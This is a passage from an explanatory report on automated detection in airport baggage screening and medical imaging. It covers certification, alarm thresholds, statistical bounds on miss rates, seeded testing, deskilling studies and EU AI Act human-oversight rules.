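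The result also applies only to the exact equipment that ECAC lists. ECAC's entry of 10 April covers one scanner model, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, with one version of the detection software and three types of tray. ECAC lists this system as meeting Standard 1, one of three standards in the European regulation. By 28 July, ECAC had extended the entry to a second scanner model, a second software version and six types of tray. Listing each version is a sensible precaution because every update could introduce new flaws.

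SeeTrue was on the list before Smiths Detection. In January, SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the "first and only" product with ECAC certification for two scanners made by other companies. ECAC's list confirms the January certification for both scanners, also at Standard 1. The July list still named only these two developers.

The Netherlands' security coordinator had already approved both companies' software after tests by TNO, a Dutch research organisation (Bielby, 2024: *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*; Passenger Terminal Today: *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*). These tests are better evidence than a company's own figures because neither company carried them out.

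Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how well the software works. ECAC's list gives no hit rates or false alarm rates, and it does not show how many weapons the software missed that a screener would have found. The regulation leaves the detailed requirements to a separate Commission decision. In breast screening, by contrast, Eisemann and colleagues have published anonymised data on all 461,818 cases, so other researchers can check the effect of leaving mammograms unread.

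Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker could use a table of hit rates for each weapon to choose which one to carry. Authorities could publish an overall false alarm rate, which would be much less useful to an attacker. They could also let independent researchers compare screeners and software on the same bags under confidentiality rules, then publish whether the software met a stated limit on the weapons lost.

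## Deciding when to rely on automated perception

Before an airport or hospital lets software clear images without human review, it has to choose an alarm threshold and work out how many more hazards a human check would catch. It also needs evidence that the software misses few enough hazards, both when it is new and after years of use. In some fields, the law limits the choice.

### Setting the threshold from costs

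Suppose an image has a probability p of showing a hazard. Passing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore better when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a search is justified when the probability of a hazard is above 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that is only about twice the probability for an average image. This calculation requires a probability that is correct for the base rate where the system is used.

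People may be able to say how many harmless bags they would search to find one bomb, even though few can say how many times worse a missed bomb is than an unnecessary search. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses a similar method to work out how a patient weighs missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%.

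Each response to an alarm needs its own threshold. Suppose a school thinks that missing a gun is 20 times as bad as sending armed police for nothing, and that sending police for nothing is 5,000 times as bad as having someone glance at a harmless clip. It should call the police when the chance of a gun is above 4.8%, but have someone look at the clip when the chance is above 0.001%.

Decision curve analysis uses the same threshold to compare whole systems. With t for the threshold probability:

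net benefit = hits / images − (false alarms / images) × t / (1 − t)

In ten million images at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the explosives detector from earlier sections finds 750 bombs and raises about 900,000 false alarms. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, those false alarms cancel out 180 of the hits, so the net benefit is the same as finding 570 bombs with no false alarms.

An operator should also compare the detector with searching no bags and with searching every bag. The detector is better than searching none only if a miss is more than 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm. Searching every bag is better than using the detector once a miss is about 36,400 times as bad. Between those values, the detector is better than either alternative, although another threshold might suit the operator better.

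Test results need reweighting before they are used in this formula. On a test set of 500 bombs and 500 harmless bags, the same detector would produce 375 hits and only 45 false alarms, which makes the false alarms look trivial. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses the same problem in medical studies that include an artificially large share of patients with the disease.

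### What a human check is worth

A person who looks at the images the machine passes can find only the hazards that the machine has missed. The number they add is:

extra hazards found per image = base rate × machine's miss rate × share of those misses the person catches

Suppose 1 in 10,000 images shows a hazard and the machine misses 10% of hazards. A person who misses 20% of hazards, independently of the machine, would catch 80% of the ones it misses, or one extra hazard per 125,000 images. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the person catches only 32% of them, as calculated earlier, or one per 312,500 images. The machine passes nearly all images, so the person has to check roughly that many to find each extra hazard.

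The table also includes staff time, assuming that the person takes 10 seconds per image and wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, and that each bag search takes five minutes.

| Share of the machine's misses caught | Images per extra hazard | Time spent looking | Extra false alarms | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125,000 | 347 hours | 6,250 | 521 hours |
| 32% | 312,500 | 868 hours | 15,625 | 1,302 hours |

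When human and software errors are correlated, finding one more hazard takes about 2,170 hours, more than a year's work for one person. That much work is easy to justify if it stops a bomb that could destroy an aircraft, but very hard to justify if it finds a pair of scissors. An airport therefore needs to know which hazards its software misses as well as how many.

When the machine misses fewer hazards, a person checking its work finds fewer additional hazards per image. If the machine missed only 2% of hazards and the person still caught 80% of those, the person would have to check 625,000 images to find one more hazard.

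The person may also perform worse than the calculation assumes, because only about one in 100,000 of the images the machine passes contains a hazard. A screener who inspects 24,000 of these bags a year would see a hazard about once every four years, and people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. Threat image projection can make hazards seem more common, but an airport that uses it should measure how often screeners catch threats that the software has missed.

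Human checks are more productive in breast screening because cancer is more common. In the German study, radiologists found one cancer for every 5,800 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. At 30 seconds for each of the two readings, that is about 97 hours of work per cancer.

### Proving a low miss rate

These calculations depend on the machine's miss rate, which is hard to establish when it is low. If a machine misses a share m of hazards, the chance that it misses none of n independent test hazards is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when m exceeds about 3/n, so we can use 3/n as an approximate upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score.

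In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and were tempted to report a risk of zero. If the complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the risk is probably below 3/n. For a hazard detector, a perfect score on 30 hazards shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 hazards, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each miss during the test raises the number required.

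| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Hazards needed to show under 1% | Hazards needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Good machines often fail a test that allows no misses. A machine with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets a limit of 1%, but has only a 22% chance of finding every hazard in a test of 300. A buyer can reduce the risk of rejecting such machines by running a larger test that allows a few misses.

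The test hazards also have to reflect the conditions of use. Three hundred images of one knife in different bags provide much less evidence than images of 300 different knives, because the machine may succeed or fail on that one knife every time. The scanner, clutter and packing should match those at the checkpoint. If 1 bag in 10,000 contains a hazard, an airport would have to search three million bags by hand to find 300 real hazards, so it will normally have to plant test items instead.

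The upper limit is useful for deciding whether a machine has been shown to be reliable enough, but it is a poor estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as a precaution can backfire in later decision calculations. After a perfect score on 300 hazards, the limit is 1%, but a statistician who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.33%. Using 1% to calculate the value of a human check would therefore make the check appear to catch three times as many missed hazards as expected, and an airport might hire reviewers when the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

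The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives an expected rate of about 0.17%, half the previous figure. The paper recommends basing the assumption on any relevant information available, such as the results of an earlier version of the same software. An operator could also repeat the calculation with several plausible rates and see whether the decision changes.

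### Comparing the machine with people at work

An airport may be justified in relying on software with a miss rate above 1% if the software misses fewer items than the screeners do. Showing that a machine is better than the current arrangement takes far fewer test hazards than showing that it is nearly perfect. In the covert tests described earlier, screeners missed 21% of the prohibited items. If software missed 10 of 100 comparable items, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 16%, so even this small test would be good evidence that it missed fewer than the screeners did.

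An automated system should be compared with people doing their ordinary job at the real base rate. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory, so a machine that missed 20% would look worse than them in a laboratory comparison, even if it would find more cancers than they do in the clinic.

Automated detection can also help less in ordinary practice than in trials. One example is the colonoscopy software mentioned earlier, which marks possible growths on the video during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without it. When Zhou's own hospital tried one of these systems in ordinary practice, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the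 software and 41.8% without it, and the hospital stopped using it. However, the hospital's test was small enough that it could have missed a real benefit.

The observer with the better average may be the wrong one to rely on if hazards differ in severity. In an invented example, a person and a machine each examine images of 900 knives and 100 guns.

| Observer | Knives missed | Guns missed | Total missed | Harm if missing a gun is 20 times as bad |
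|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 45 | 20 | 65 | 445 |
| Person | 108 | 4 | 112 | 188 |

The machine misses far fewer weapons in total, but the person does better overall if missing a gun is more than about four times as bad as missing a knife. Operators should therefore report results by type of hazard and agree on how much weight to give each type before they see the scores. Reporting by type requires more test images. If a test contains 300 hazards split equally among ten types and none are missed, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% overall but 10% for each type.

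### Checking the system in service

A successful test applies to the software, scanners and bags in use at the time. Performance can drift as the images or equipment change, as in the British breast-screening study where the software's scores shifted. Drift is easy to overlook when the machine clears images by itself, because a missed hazard is recorded the same way as a harmless image.

Seeded tests, in which the operator plants known hazards among ordinary images, can reveal a rise in the machine's miss rate. Suppose a machine normally misses 5% of hazards and the operator plants 200 a month. If the operator investigates whenever the machine misses 17 or more in a month, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three and a half years. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the operator has a 79% chance of noticing in the first month and a 96% chance within two. With only 20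 planted hazards a month, collecting one month's worth of this evidence would take ten months.

The way the operator plants the hazards determines which faults a test can detect. Rerunning a fixed set of old images after every software update is easy and shows whether the update has made the software miss something it used to find, but it can't reveal a fault in the scanner because the test doesn't use the scanner. Projecting stored threat images onto scans of today's bags tests the software against current clutter, but it won't show whether the scanner produces a blurred or faded image of a real weapon. Sending a real object through the checkpoint tests the whole process, including whether staff respond to the alarm, but it is too slow for most sites to do hundreds of times a month.

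Seeded tests cover only hazards that someone has thought to plant. An operator should add new types of hazard when police or other airports report them, and withhold some from the supplier so that the supplier can't train the software on them.

### Loss of human skill

People who depend on a machine may become worse at doing the task without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. This would matter whenever the machine breaks down. It would also make human checks less useful, since a person who has stopped searching carefully catches fewer of the hazards the machine misses.

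The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using colonoscopy software in late 2021. As Zhou explains, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

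Software may have changed how the doctors searched. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the software was on. If doctors learn to wait for the marks, they may search less widely when there are none.

However, the Polish study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. But the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a change in that time could explain it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as other possible explanations, and reports finding no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

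A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

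| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the software was removed differed reliably from its results before. The trial was too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

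The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who switch back and forth might search less carefully on the days without it, then return to searching carefully once they stop using it entirely. Neither study tested this or followed doctors who had used the software for many years.

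An airport could measure deskilling more directly by having screeners work some sessions without the software and tracking their hit rates on projected threats. These sessions would also give them practice. If screeners' ability to catch the software's misses fell by about a fifth, as adenoma detection did in Poland, a check that had found one extra hazard per 125,000 images would find one per 158,000.

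### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has rules on human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out these rules as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

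- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

Under Article 14, human oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but a person does not have to look at every image. The provider can build the oversight into the product or leave some of it to the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer. The article sets no minimum for how many of the machine's errors the person must catch.

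The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face on camera. At least two competent people must each verify a match separately before a deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. A second reviewer may help less than expected, because people often make the same mistakes. In the face recognition experiment described earlier, White participants misjudged 45% of the pairs of Black faces, so two White reviewers could easily confirm the same false match.

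These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain existing safety laws. The *Annex I* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which gives the list as it stood before the 2026 changes, includes medical devices among those products.

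The standards are still mostly unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026. Companies that follow the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements.

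Under the 2026 regulation, a supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This could discourage suppliers from making major improvements to old classifiers, because the improved versions would have to comply in full.

The AI Act leaves airport baggage software, like other aviation security equipment, to the sector's own regulation, and Article 14 does not bind its suppliers directly. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 102* requires future rules for this equipment to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account", which leaves the Commission considerable freedom. That obligation began on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 102*.

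Under the sector's more specific rules on alarm-only viewing, described in the previous section, software may clear images, but a screener must resolve the software's weapon alarms, and explosives alarms usually need a second search. The European Commission also lets airports install the software only if it has, or is awaiting, an official mark called the "EU Stamp".

The aviation rules therefore divide tasks between people and machines according to the type of error, while Article 14 mainly gives people the means to intervene. A hospital or school complying with Article 14 would still have to decide when its staff should intervene, and should test whether their interventions help.

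### The dispute over human oversight

Supporters of human oversight believe it protects against failures nobody predicted, such as a flaw that makes a classifier miss the same kind of hazard at every site. They also expect people to notice unfamiliar dangers, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

For hazards that an operator can anticipate, seeded tests, which use planted examples, reveal software failures faster than human viewing does. Suppose an update makes the software miss every example of a weapon that appears in one bag out of 100,000. An airport that inspects 200,000 bags would encounter about two such weapons a week. A screener who viewed every image might find one or both, but might not realise that they were part of a pattern. If the airport planted 20 examples a week, it would find that the software had missed all 20 and could stop using it the same week. Human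 viewing is more valuable for weapons that nobody has thought to plant.

Human oversight also makes someone responsible for a decision, which software can't be. That person has the authority to correct the decision and an obligation to explain it. A passenger whose bag triggers an alarm can talk to a screener, and a patient can ask a doctor why the hospital wants more tests.

Critics reply that human oversight can create false confidence. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat it "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. People don't always judge a system's decisions well, partly because it may be unclear how the system reached them. Oversight can also lower performance, as when the radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI and did worse than the AI would have done alone.

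*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts most of the burden of addressing automation bias on providers, who must enable overseers to be aware of it, and does too little about other causes, such as the system's design and the setting where people use it. The paper also argues that the providers' duty is hard to enforce. The baggage experiments support part of this argument, since screeners who knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates still used it poorly. Awareness is unlikely to help a radiologist who has 30 seconds per image or a screener whose supervisor complains about every unnecessary search.

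Another objection is that oversight can leave a person answerable for errors they had little chance of catching. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the person catches 32% of the machine's misses, so even when working at their normal standard they would let through about two in three. Disciplining them for one of these would not make the next hazard easier to see, and it might lead them to flag many more harmless images to protect themselves.

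Much of this dispute arises because people use "oversight" to mean several different jobs. When hazards are rare, reviewing every image the machine passes takes a lot of work for each hazard found, and its value depends on how many of the machine's misses people catch. Investigating alarms is usually more productive, because an alarm is much more likely to involve a hazard than an image the machine passed. Someone also has to monitor the system and stop it when seeded tests or unusual results reveal a fault, which is worth doing even if nobody reviews individual images.

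Responsibility can be divided the same way. A screener can fairly be held responsible for dismissing an explosives alarm against the rules, provided they had enough time to deal with it properly. The manager who chose the threshold, or who ended the seeded tests to save money, should be held responsible for the hazards that the machine passed and no one saw.
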